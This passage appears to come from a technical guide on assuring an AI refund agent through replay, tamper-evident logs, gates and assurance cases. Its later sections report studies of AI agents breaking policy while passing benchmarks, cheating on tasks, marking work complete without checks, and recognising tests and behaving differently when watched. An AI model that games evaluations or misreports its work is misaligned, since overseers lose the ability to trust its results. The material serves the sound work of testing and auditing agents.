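That gives 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight, although the agent is the same. Unanimity rates are comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

The IBM experiments covered 2,957 runs of two invented financial tasks. In one task, agents decided what to do about faulty data. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, ran each of 50 cases three times. All three runs reached the same decision in 84% of cases, used the same set of tools in 56%, and used them in the same order in only 26%. In three cases of the other task, another model used the same sequence of tools every time but reached different decisions.

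A different sequence of tool calls may be harmless, for example if the agent looks up the same two facts in the opposite order. The difference mattered more when a trade had a negative price. All three runs recorded a decision to quarantine the record, but only one also called the tool that alerts a human. The logs omitted the arguments and results of the calls, so it is impossible to tell from them whether the alert went through. The runs may not have agreed on the decision either, because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it could not find a valid decision in the model's reply.

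*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) corrected several of these weaknesses. Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, each ran 100 cases three times, and the software rejected unreadable decisions instead of filling in a default. After exclusions, 570 of the 600 runs remained.

| Model | Decision | Order of tools | Order, arguments and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
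| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

These percentages are the average share of runs that gave the most common result, not unanimity rates. A case in which two of three runs agree scores 67% on this measure but zero for unanimity, so the percentages cannot be compared with the earlier 84% and 26%.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and decided to escalate in all three runs. But in one run, its search of past repairs used a slightly different phrase and found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 similar cases. This difference was visible only in the tool calls' arguments and results. Some of the other differences were trivial, such as rewording the reason for escalating, so 45% agreement does not mean that the agent's work differed meaningfully in the other 55%.

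Agreement is also meaningful only if the records are complete. Khatchadourian took 48 runs of a simpler task by two small models and deleted the first tool call from every record, then all the calls. Agreement stayed at 100% both times because every run of a case had lost the same calls. Checking for required tools caught only half of the altered records, since the tools were optional in the other half. Comparing each record with a separate list of completed calls caught them all. For refunds, the payment service's records can serve as that list.

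### Replay after an update and after a failure

Before releasing a new version, the shop might replay 200 past requests against frozen tools. It should also replay them with the old version to measure the ordinary variation. If the old version's decisions differ from the recorded ones in 12 cases and the new version's in 26, the update probably caused about 14 of the changes. Staff should read all 26, because the counts don't show which 14 the update caused. Totals alone could mislead, because the number of refunds would stay the same if the new version paid five that the old one had refused and refused five that the old one had paid.

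OpenAI has tried something similar on a much larger scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the replies to predict how often each kind of bad behaviour would occur after release. Where the rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they had predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons, compared with 7 of 13 using OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, their estimates of the rates were on average no better than assuming that nothing would change.

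Their largest error was in predicting a form of cheating called calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The main cause seems to have been a mismatch between the replay environment and the real one. Most of their other large errors had the same cause, and they identify tools that depend on outside data as a particular difficulty. For an agent that works mainly through tools, the quality of the simulated tools may therefore matter more than the number of recorded requests.

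Replay can also test an explanation for a failure. Suppose the refund agent paid an undeserved $80 after the customer threatened to post a bad review. A reader of the record may blame the threat, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading cannot distinguish a cause from a coincidence. They recommend returning to the same point and changing only the suspected cause. *AgentRewind* could be used for this, since it restores the earlier steps from the record and then makes one real call to the model.

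The shop could run the decision 20 times with the threat and 20 times with a neutral sentence of the same length. If the agent pays 14 times with the threat and 3 times without it, the threat very likely contributed. If it pays 14 times with the threat and 13 times without it, the explanation is probably wrong, and rewriting the prompt to resist threats would not fix the problem.

None of this shows that a decision was right. In the experiment with deleted calls, one model had to escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more. Given a difference of 2,000 cents, it chose "investigate" in all three runs, which was consistent but wrong. Khatchadourian also compared two AI gates on 108 invented banking situations with known right answers. The gate that repeated its verdicts more consistently (98.7% agreement, against 93.1%) was right less often (54.5% of the time, against 82.6%). It gave the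 same wrong verdict on all three attempts in 46 situations.

A replay set therefore needs an answer key. For each of the 200 requests, somebody who has not seen the agent's decision should write down what the customer was owed. Otherwise, an agent that has always refunded late parcels by mistake will pass every replay, and a new version that corrects the mistake will look like the faulty one.

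## Tracing a decision and re-deriving it from the record

The gate is deterministic, so its verdicts can be reproduced exactly, unlike the agent's proposals. If the shop stores the proposed call and the facts and rules the gate used with each verdict, anyone can later perform a decision replay by running the gate again and checking that the result matches.

*Faramesh* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' actions, distinguishes replay from re-execution. Replay does not rerun the agent's reasoning, repeat the action or change any data. The paper calls a record complete if an investigator can use it to recompute the verdict and check for tampering without access to the agent or any live system.

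A model's output can still be part of the replay if the software stores it as an input. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), which tests AI sellers, starts its replay from the text the seller's model wrote and recomputes only the fixed steps that follow. If the shop adds a model's risk score to its gate, it can store the score and start the replay from there. Replay can then confirm that a score of 12% led to "allow", but not that the model would give 12% again.

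### The record of a $240 refund

Suppose a customer asks for $240 because a lamp arrived broken. The shop's record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | 5821 | Find the matching payment |
| Time of proposal | 2 November 2026, 16:05:10 | Put events in order |
| Release | 41 | Find the exact model, prompt and tools |
| What the agent had read | The customer's message, two photographs, order 7714 | See what the proposal was based on |
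| Agent's stated reason | "Lamp arrived broken" | Compare with the photographs |
| Proposed call | Issue refund, order 7714, $240.00, US dollars | Give the gate the same request |
| Unapproved total so far that day | $4,400 | Recompute the daily cap |
| Rules | Version 7 | Load the rules then in force |
| Verdict | Review, under rule 4 | Compare with the recomputed verdict |
| Approval | Staff member 12, 16:31:02, for $240.00 on order 7714 | Check that a person approved this exact refund |
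| Outcome | Payment service's reference, $240.00 paid at 16:31:20 | Check that the payment matched the approval and came after it |

To replay the verdict, an investigator loads version 7 of the rules and enters the proposed call and the $4,400 total. The refund tool is on the allow-list, no details are missing, and $240 is not above $1,000. Because $240 is above $100, rule 4 returns "review", which matches the record.

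A mismatch would mean that somebody had altered the record, the investigator had loaded the wrong rules, or the gate had used a fact the record lacks. The last is an easy mistake to make. For instance, if the shop later gives loyal customers a higher limit, it also has to start recording whether each customer was loyal at the time of the decision.

The shop must keep its old rules too. *Quipu* (Brown, 2026) describes a database that checks what agents write to it and stores every past version of its rules. In a scripted test with a rule change partway through, replaying the 50 earlier verdicts under the old rule reproduced all of them, whereas the new rule would have made them all look wrong. When Quipu refuses a change, however, it keeps the verdict but discards the change the agent tried to make, so an auditor can replay refusals only in part. The shop should store refused calls in full.

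### The same refund under a different rule

The managers might consider raising the limit for unapproved refunds from $100 to $250. When replayed with the new limit, the $240 refund passes rule 4. The refund would bring the day's total to $4,640, which is below the cap, so the verdict changes to "allow". The shop could replay a year of stored calls under the new rule in minutes and list every verdict that changes. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that two companies already sell this kind of replay for ordinary access permissions.

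But this result holds only for that call with that total. Suppose staff had approved two refunds of $200 each earlier in the day. Under the new limit, both would have gone out without approval and counted towards the cap, bringing the total to $4,800. The $240 refund would then have raised it to $5,040, and the verdict would have been "review" after all. To get the right verdict, the shop has to replay the day's calls in order and update the total after each one.

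Even a replay of the full day assumes that everyone would have made the same requests, because the log contains only the requests they actually made. If a stricter rule had refused the $240 refund, the agent might have proposed a smaller one, or the customer might have sent three claims for $80 each.

Estimating them requires more than a log. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) restores a saved copy of the agent's environment, tries a different action and runs the agent from there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a method that instead needs a causal model of how the world responds to each action. The shop has neither a saved copy nor a reliable model of its customers. The managers can therefore use replay to find out which past verdicts a new rule would have changed, but not how much money the rule would have saved.

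### Finding the right files

Complete records are of little use if nobody can find the relevant parts. In *Reliable Before Profitable*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this with QuantHarness, their system for developing stock-trading strategies with AI agents. They took 44 records of past runs and gave an AI auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, three versions of each.

| What the auditor received | Evidence it located correctly | Decisions replayed |
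|---|---|---|
| Files organised by stage, with links and an index | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files, numbered but not organised | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

For each replay, a program used the files the auditor had located to repeat the technical checks on the strategy, test the strategy again on historical prices, and recompute whether the system would accept it. The program took an AI reviewer's approval from the record instead of asking the reviewer again.

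The auditor replayed no decisions from the unorganised files because it had only twelve lookups per record but needed at least 21 different items, and only the organised version let it request several at once. With unlimited time, an auditor might have replayed all 44 decisions from the unorganised files, since they had the same contents as the organised version. Extra time would not have helped an auditor who had only the final files, because they lacked the necessary evidence. The result is a good argument for an index, since investigators are usually short of time after an incident.

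In 14 of the 44 records, Mao and colleagues had switched off a check, and the system had accepted a strategy they had altered after approval. The replays reproduced those 14 wrong decisions as faithfully as the correct ones.

### Grades of evidence

In a November 2026 survey of trading agents, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, rank evidence much as auditors do. For the $240 refund, their grades would look like this, from weakest to strongest:

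| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Its statement that the lamp arrived broken |
| Internal records | The shop's log of the call, verdict and approval |
| Re-performance | The recomputed verdict |
| Inspection of the model | Measurements of the model's internal activity, if the shop has access to it |
| Outside confirmation | The payment service's statement that it paid $240 |

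The best evidence depends on the question, though the ranking is a sensible default. The payment service can confirm that the customer received $240, but not that anybody at the shop approved the refund. The recomputed verdict shows that the gate should have requested a review, but not that the software waited for the answer.

Ren and colleagues also looked for five items that a reviewer would need to reconstruct a trade: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from the order to its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. The studies they reviewed recorded at most three of the five. They call their coding provisional, partly because they could read some studies only as abstracts or summaries. Trading firms may also keep better records than researchers do. The $240 record contains all five items, which suggests that studies omit them more out of habit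 than because they are technically difficult to record.

### Links in both directions

The $240 record is evidence about one refund. To use it as evidence about a limit, the shop needs traceability, meaning links people can follow in both directions between a hazard and the records of daily operation.

| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent pays a large refund that the customer does not deserve |
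| Requirement | A person approves every refund above $100 before payment |
| Gate | Rule 4, version 7 |
| Test | A refund of $100.01 must produce "review" |
| Operating record | Request 5821: $240 approved at 16:31:02 and paid at 16:31:20 |

A reviewer can find hazards that lack protection by following the links forward from each one. For example, the links from the hazard "the agent promises a refund it cannot pay" do not lead to a gate.

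Following the links backward reveals actions and rules that nobody can explain. A payment with no recorded verdict may have bypassed the gate. If a rule isn't linked to a requirement, it may be left over from an old promotion, and nobody can tell whether it is safe to delete.

The links also help after a mistake. If the shop discovers that a product page listed the wrong return period for a week, it can find every refund for which the agent had read that page.

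### Evidence that has gone stale

A test result is evidence only about the version that the tester ran. *BTAE* (Yang and Li, 2026) describes a system for governing coding agents that links specifications, code, tests and results, and stores a hash of each file that a test result depends on. If one byte of those files changes, the old pass becomes stale, and the system will not accept the work as finished until the tests have run again. The system distinguishes a stale pass from a failed test, because a stale pass is no longer evidence for or against the code.

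Yang and Li tried 560 faulty changes, including outdated approvals, invalid test evidence and edits outside the permitted files. A strong conventional setup, with version control, automated tests and protected code, accepted 49.5% of them. Their system accepted 11.1% when the agent could not alter the system's own settings or code, and 25.4% when it could. The remaining gaps were in files not written in Python and in code that a program loads indirectly while running. The system rejected none of 60 ordinary valid changes but rejected all 15 valid changes in a separate test of indirect loading. Yang and Li chose the faults and tested the system on its own code, so the percentages would differ elsewhere.

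If every change made every result stale, the shop would repeat work needlessly. By tracing which files each result depended on, Yang and Li cut the number of stale results by 79% on average. The shop can repeat its automated tests after any change, but it needs to think about when to repeat slower ones. A new model makes the results of the 200 replayed requests stale, although the answer key remains valid. It does not affect the measured accuracy of the human approvers unless it changes the kind of requests that reach them. A redesigned approval screen makes that accuracy measurement stale but leaves the replay results valid. The shop should also set a maximum age for its evidence because, as Ren and colleagues point out, a company that hosts a model can update it, so the model in use may not be the one the shop tested.

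Approvals can go stale in the same way. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) compares two ways to detect this. The first checks for any change in the system's state, and the second checks only for changes in the facts that matter to the decision. Both caught all 15 stale approvals in a set of constructed cases. In a separate stress test, the first method required 74 repeat decisions and the second required none. For example, correcting the spelling of a customer's name should not require someone to approve the $240 again.

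Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 real work sessions with GitHub's Copilot agent to find out how often coding agents leave their last change unchecked. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human message to the next, and 893 of these included changes to code. A program searched those episodes for a check made after the last change and found none in 25.1% of them. Khan and K S estimated the program's error rates by inspecting samples by hand, and their corrected estimate was 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. The agent also marked 322 to-do items as completed after editing files, and 57.8% of those had no check between the edit and being marked completed.

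All the sessions came from one author's computer, so the rate may be quite different for other developers. The rate also depends on what counts as a check. The first version of the program gave 42.1%, mainly because it did not detect informal checks such as importing the changed code. Only 4.5% of the checks were formal tests, and many just ran the changed program, so probably well under three-quarters of episodes ended with thorough testing.

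### What a hash chain proves

Records are also weaker evidence if somebody could have changed them later. A hash chain makes such changes visible. The software calculates a hash for each log entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, entry n)

If somebody changes the $240 in request 5821 to $140, the stored hash no longer matches the entry. Recalculating that hash breaks the link to the next entry, so every later hash must be recalculated too. A person who controls the whole log could do this, so the shop should regularly give the newest hash to an outsider, such as its accountant. A digital signature adds evidence that the holder of a particular key signed the entry.

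Neither method proves that an entry was true when the software wrote it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that hashes alone do not establish who wrote a record or whether anybody authorised the action. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem by making the software around a coding agent write false records. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28.

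Records can also be misleading without tampering. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used research tool. In 19 of 28 runs, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had requested and the software had rejected.

They found these gaps because they had kept a second log, outside the agent's software, of the messages between that software and the model. Comparing the two logs in both directions exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. AI models that read only the agent's own record did much worse on another set of records. One detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean records, while another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Keeping a second log therefore seems to help more than using a better model to read the agent's own record.

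For refunds, the payment service's records already serve as a second log. Here too, each log has to be checked against the other, because a refund that appears as paid in the shop's log but not in the payment service's records may never have reached the customer.

Hash chains also can't reveal that the newest log entries are missing, because the remaining ones still form a valid chain. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested this with Oathpost, which saves each verdict before returning it. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of injected fault and nearly 156,000 requests, no returned verdict was missing from the log. Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed each entry before writing it to disk. Crashes in five runs lost seven verdicts that Oathpost had already returned, and every chain still passed verification.

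*HANSARD* (2026) recommends numbering the entries, so that a missing one leaves a visible gap. Numbering reveals entries missing from the end only if somebody outside knows what the last number should be.

Shaw also found verdicts in the log for 287 requests that never received an answer, and another 4,548 verdicts that arrived after the two-second time limit. An "allow" in the log therefore doesn't prove that the action happened. Saving first also slows the system, to a median of about 58 decisions a second for one customer organisation in Shaw's tests on a laptop, though that is still ample for the shop.

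### Damaging the record on purpose

The shop can test its evidence by deleting or altering parts of a copy and checking whether the auditor still reaches the right conclusion. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes three conclusions. A claim is supported if the evidence covers every relevant action and each one complied. It is contradicted if the evidence establishes even one violation. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record.

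The claim to test might be "In November, a person approved every refund above $100 before payment." All the month's refunds complied. The tester makes one change at a time.

| Change to the copy | Correct conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | Supported |
| Delete the approval for request 5821, leaving a gap in the numbering | Undecidable |
| Delete all approvals from the last day of the month | Undecidable, even though the chain is valid |
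| Change the approved amount from $240 to $140 without updating the hash | Undecidable |
| Add a $300 payment to both logs, with a complete approval log that contains no approval for it | Contradicted |

An auditor who reports a violation after the first deletion is mistaken, because a missing record proves that the approval never happened only if the approval log is complete.

Solozobov used eight versions of the evidence, one complete and seven damaged, across 64 invented cases. For example, some damaged versions lacked the approval or the rule that applied, and others contained conflicting identities. A checker that tested only whether a trace existed wrongly declared the evidence sufficient in 75% of cases. One that looked for a ledger entry or similar record made the same mistake in 50%. A checker that examined each required fact never made this mistake, but it classified only 56% of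 the individual facts correctly.

*Adversarial Evidence-Plane Robustness for Bounded Agent Assurance* (2026) tested a system designed to be cautious by applying fourteen kinds of damage to three sets of records, which produced 126 assessments of claims. The system was exactly right in 56 and safely cautious in 47, but in 23 it concluded something that the remaining evidence did not justify. It failed the test because the target was zero such errors. Nineteen of the 23 errors were in reconstructing what the agent had done, mainly because the system rejected all the evidence when only part of it was damaged. If the shop loses one hour of its log, it should report that hour as undecidable and still say what it can establish about the rest of the month.

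### Full records and privacy

A record detailed enough for every kind of replay contains customers' messages, photographs and addresses, and may also contain passwords. Khan and K S found text resembling credentials in 1,326 raw log entries across 16 of the 45 sessions. An agent searching for a working credential, like the one at PocketOS, could find one in such a log.

Their own system removes sensitive text before saving, and its log contained no messages and no detectable credentials. Removing the text before saving is the safest method, but it rules out input replay, because nobody can rerun the agent on a message the shop never stored.

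*aiAuthZ* (2026) encrypts sensitive content and calculates the chain from hashes of the content. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted content and keeps the hashes, so the chain stays valid. *Mandato* (2026) also replaces sensitive values with hashes. If a customer later produces the original message, an investigator can check it against the stored hash. But a plain hash does not hide a phone number, because a computer can try every possible number until one matches. The software should therefore add random data before calculating the hash, and erase that data along with the content.

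Deleting whole entries is harder. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explains that an organization must either keep enough old hashes to verify the chain or accept that nobody can check the part of the chain from before a certain date.

The shop can avoid much of the conflict because its gate needs little personal information. The order number, amount, daily total, rule version and verdict are enough for decision replay, and the shop could keep them for years. Unless the law requires otherwise, it could erase messages and photographs after six months, when few customers are likely to dispute a refund. An investigator could still recompute the verdict on request 5821 and confirm that somebody approved the $240 before payment, but could no longer check whether the lamp was broken.

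## Combining the evidence in an assurance case

The shop now has results from gate tests, approver measurements, recovery drills and replays, and somebody has to decide whether they justify letting the refund agent handle real money. An assurance case explains the reasoning behind that decision so that an outsider can check it. Engineers usually call an assurance case a safety case when its main concern is safety.

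### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the gate blocks every refund above $1,000". Evidence, such as a test report, establishes a relevant fact. An argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, supports the claim. Engineers usually draw the case as a tree, with the most general claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

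Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, uses the same tree with different names. A claim is a "goal", an argument step is a "strategy" and a piece of evidence is a "solution". The notation also has symbols for the setting in which a goal applies, for assumptions, and for goals that nobody has supported yet. Marking unsupported goals in a diagram makes them easier to notice than they would be in a long report.

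A tidy argument tree can still contain poor reasoning, so *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes stricter rules for the argument. In many assurance cases, the smaller claims only make the larger one likely. Bloomfield and Rushby want steps in which the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. Suppose the shop argues that the agent is acceptable because every hazard on its list has a working control. This follows only if the list is complete, so completeness becomes a "side claim" that needs its own evidence. If that evidence doesn't exist yet, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a side claim that reads "something missing here", which stays in the diagram until somebody replaces it.

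They also ask how well the evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. One measure they discuss compares the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true with its probability if c is false:

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

The weight is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the shop has paid no refund above $1,000 in six months. If the agent rarely proposes one, this record might be certain with a working gate and 90% likely with a broken one, so its weight is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. If a tester submits 20 such refunds and none goes through, a broken gate might produce that outcome 5% of the time, so the weight is 0.95/1.05, or about 0.9. These probabilities are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rating them as low, medium or high.

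A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not support the claim, for example because the tester ran the previous release. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a $300 payment that nobody approved. Someone has to show that each defeater is mistaken, or change the system or the case to address it. The case is ready when nobody knows of a credible doubt that would change the conclusion, and the people responsible have examined and accepted the smaller doubts that remain.

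### A case for the refund agent

The shop's top claim could be:

"Release 41 of the refund agent is acceptable for paying refunds in this shop, at up to 100 requests a day. It can pay at most $5,000 a day without a person's approval, the shop can recover from a failure within four hours, and an investigator can reconstruct every payment."

Four smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Main evidence |
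|---|---|
| The gate blocks forbidden refunds and enforces the daily total | Boundary tests, altered rules, simultaneous refunds and attempts to bypass the gate |
| A person who could refuse approves every refund that needs approval | Tests of single-use permissions, an access review and seeded requests |
| The shop recovers within four hours and pays each refund once | Drills with injected faults and a timed full recovery |
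| An investigator can reconstruct every payment | Replayed verdicts, comparison with the payment service and tests on damaged copies of the log |

The argument also needs two side claims. One is that the managers have agreed the shop could bear a loss of $5,000 a day. The other is that the version in use is the one the testers examined.

Next, somebody who wants the case to fail should write the defeaters, together with the result that would prove each one right.

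| Defeater | Test | The defeater stands if |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can pay without using the gate | A tester tries to pay with every key, file and tool the agent can reach | One payment succeeds |
| The gate's author overlooked the same cases in the tests | Somebody else writes new cases without seeing the gate | The gate allows one forbidden refund |
| Busy approvers miss undeserved requests | Seeded requests, sorted by how many cases the approver had already handled | Approvers catch fewer than 68% |
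| A lost reply leads to a second payment | The tester discards 300 replies after payment | One customer receives two refunds |
| The log omits some refunds | Staff compare the log with the payment service's records in both directions | One payment has no verdict |
| Recovery takes more than four hours | Staff time a full recovery with 100 refunds to check | The drill takes longer |

The defeater about recovery time would probably succeed, since the claim says four hours and the shop's own estimate was four hours and 40 minutes. The managers could change the system by automating the comparison of refunds, or change the claim by accepting a target of five hours. Either is legitimate if they record which they chose and why. It would not be legitimate to keep the four-hour claim and hope that the drill goes well.

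Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend a counter-case, an argument for the opposite of the top claim. An opponent of the refund agent might argue that it can lose the shop $10,000 in ten minutes. The daily total resets at midnight, so the gate's rules would allow the agent to pay 50 refunds of $100 just before midnight and another 50 just after. If the managers meant $5,000 in any 24 hours, the written rule is wrong, and no test based on it would reveal the error. The opponent might also point out that the agent could promise a customer $3,000 in a message. This does not disprove the top claim, which covers only payments, but the shop should either add a check on messages or list such promises among the doubts it has knowingly accepted.

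*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one method of scoring confidence in an assurance case, which writes the number of resolved defeaters beside the total. The refund agent would score 5|6 if only the defeater about recovery time remained unresolved. But the method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and anyone could improve the score by adding trivial defeaters and resolving them.

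Probabilities are hard to combine. If the shop is 95% sure of each of the four smaller claims, its confidence that all four are true could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, depending on how far the doubts overlap. The 95% figures are also only judgements. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which tried Assurance 2.0 on advanced AI systems, notes that even Bloomfield and Rushby consider the absolute values of little significance and recommend using them only for comparisons. The shop could reasonably use such numbers to decide which claim to test next, but not to decide whether to launch.

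### Evidence of different strengths

An assurance case for an AI agent has to combine results that mean different things. Huang (2026) proposed an assurance ledger for this purpose in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*. For each requirement, the ledger records what evidence would be enough, what evidence exists, and which version of the system it describes. The ledger also distinguishes four levels of strength for claims.

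| Strength | What it establishes | Refund agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact guarantee | The requirement holds in every run, under stated assumptions | No refund above $1,000 goes out, if every refund passes through the gate |
| Result on a named test set | The requirement held in those tests | The gate gave the right verdict in every boundary test |
| Statistical bound | Failures are rarer than a stated rate, with a stated confidence | Lost replies cause duplicates less than 1% of the time, with 95% confidence |
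| Description | Something happened | The agent paid 3,000 refunds in November |

Statistical bounds on the same system can be combined. If at most 1% of refunds are duplicates and at most 1% are missing from the log, at most 2% have either fault. The confidence falls from 95% to 90%, because either bound could be wrong. A description adds nothing to this calculation, and a result on a test set adds to it only if the shop can also argue that real requests resemble the tests.

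Bounds on bad outcomes do not limit broken rules either. Huang separates the two with a simple inequality:

P(rule broken) ≤ P(bad outcome) + P(rule broken despite a good outcome)

Suppose the shop checks whether customers receive what they are owed and finds that at most 1% do not. That limits the first term on the right but not the second. Paying a customer the $250 they were owed counts as a good outcome even if no one approved the payment. To limit the second term, the shop has to check the refunds with good outcomes for missing approvals.

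### The 456 telecom runs

Huang tested the ledger on published records of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, handling customer service for a simulated phone company. The records came from τ²-bench, which also supplied the airline tasks for the gate experiment. They covered 114 tasks with four runs each, or 456 runs. Huang applied one method after another and counted the runs that at least one had flagged.

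| Method | What it looks for | Runs it flags | Total flagged so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own scoring | A wrong outcome | 231 | 231 |
| Rule checker | A breach of any of 19 rules from the company's policy | 338 | 391 |
| Support checker | An action or statement that the agent's own information does not support | 117 | 401 |
| Early-warning monitor | Signs that a run will fail | 183 | 407 |

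All 160 runs that the rule checker added had good outcomes according to the benchmark. In one, the agent read that a customer's contract had ended and restored the phone line anyway, which the policy forbids. The benchmark required only that the agent hand the customer over to a person, which it did, so the run received full marks. The agent broke this rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied, and 22 of the 30 counted as successes.

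Following the rules did not guarantee sensible behaviour. In another run, the agent checked a customer's data use, found that 8.7 of 15 gigabytes had been used, and told the customer there was plenty left, then sold them another gigabyte for $2. The agent broke no rule, because it had checked the usage and the price as the policy required, but the only reason to buy a top-up is that the data has run out. The support checker is meant to catch this kind of mistake.

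The early-warning monitor is not independent of the benchmark, because Huang trained it on the benchmark's scores and it learned to repeat them. It flagged 161 of the 231 runs that failed the benchmark, where about 93 would be expected if the two were unrelated, but counting this agreement as separate support would count the same evidence twice. The monitor flagged none of the 30 runs with a forbidden restoration.

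That leaves 49 runs that no method flagged. Huang does not call them compliant, because each method can find only the faults it checks for. For instance, an agent that gave a customer false information about a competitor's prices might pass all four methods. Learning more about the 49 runs would require an independent audit or a check for a new kind of fault.

The experiment is better evidence about how methods overlap than about how often agents fail. The 407 flagged runs are not a reliable failure rate because the total depends on which rules count, and Huang left out a formatting rule that the agent had broken in 452 runs. All 20 rules, including the excluded one, are one reading of one company's policy, and the checkers were simple stand-ins for more advanced methods.

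In 456 runs, the agent never broke the rule against making several tool calls in one message, but this result only puts an upper bound on the rate of breaches. Treating all the runs as independent would give a bound of 0.66%. Huang counted the 114 tasks instead of their repeated runs and obtained a bound of 2.6%.

### What a gate can decide

Huang's last addition was a gate that refuses to restore a line once the agent has read that the line's contract has ended. The gate rejected all 30 forbidden calls from the records. The total stayed at 407 because the rule checker had already flagged those runs, but the gate supports a stronger claim. The ledger showed 30 breaches before the gate was added, and the rule now holds in every run, provided that every such call passes through the gate and the gate still has the contract record. Huang did not continue the runs after each refusal, so it is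 unknown what the agent would have done next.

A gate can use only the information available when a call is proposed. It can therefore enforce any rule of the form "never do this after that", but not a rule such as "run a diagnostic after every repair". A checker run on the finished record can at least detect a missing diagnostic.

Huang also proves more generally that if two situations look identical to a checker but have opposite right answers, the checker must be wrong in one of them. Suppose two customers send the shop the same message and equally convincing photographs, but only one of the vases is really broken. No gate that relies on the message and photographs can get both right, however good its model is. To do better, the shop would need new information, perhaps by asking for the vase back. The phone company's gate has the same limit if the company's records show a contract as active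 when it has ended.

### Agents that recognise tests

One defeater for every test that involves a live model is that the model may have detected the test and behaved differently. If so, good results may be a poor guide to how it would treat real customers.

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, reviewers who could measure the model's internal activity linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum user cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how those choices changed the results, or even in which direction.

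A model can recognise a test without saying so, so reading its output will not settle whether it did. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. More broadly, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

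There is some evidence for the obvious fear that models behave better when they suspect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line only reduced the previous version's rate from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with one task, and peralice calls the results tentative. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. That difference might have another cause, since obvious dangers look like tests and are also easier to avoid.

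Other evidence points the opposite way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety evaluations with similar situations in real use at OpenAI. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test improved performance if the stated purpose was correct and worsened it if it was wrong. This may also explain the drop in Fable 5.2's cheating, because the added line hinted at the benchmark's purpose by mentioning that it measured behaviour. In one *SayDo* task, a robot's model suspected that it was being tested, guessed that the testers probably wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it, although it had also considered that refusing might be correct.

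The shop therefore cannot correct its results by a fixed amount. It can, however, work out which evidence depends on the agent's choices. Awareness weakens these results:

- how often the agent proposes forbidden refunds
- how it reacts to a timeout in a live recovery trial
- how it decides replayed requests
- whether it finds a way around the gate when a tester asks it to try

Ordinary code produces the results of the boundary tests, single-use permissions, idempotency keys and replayed verdicts, so they don't depend on whether a model detects that it is being tested. Evidence of this kind is the main support for the $5,000 limit on unapproved refunds. To keep that evidence independent of the model, a person or a script should carry out the attempts to bypass the gate, since an agent might not make a full effort. If the approvers know about the seeded requests, those requests have the same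 weakness as live tests of the agent.

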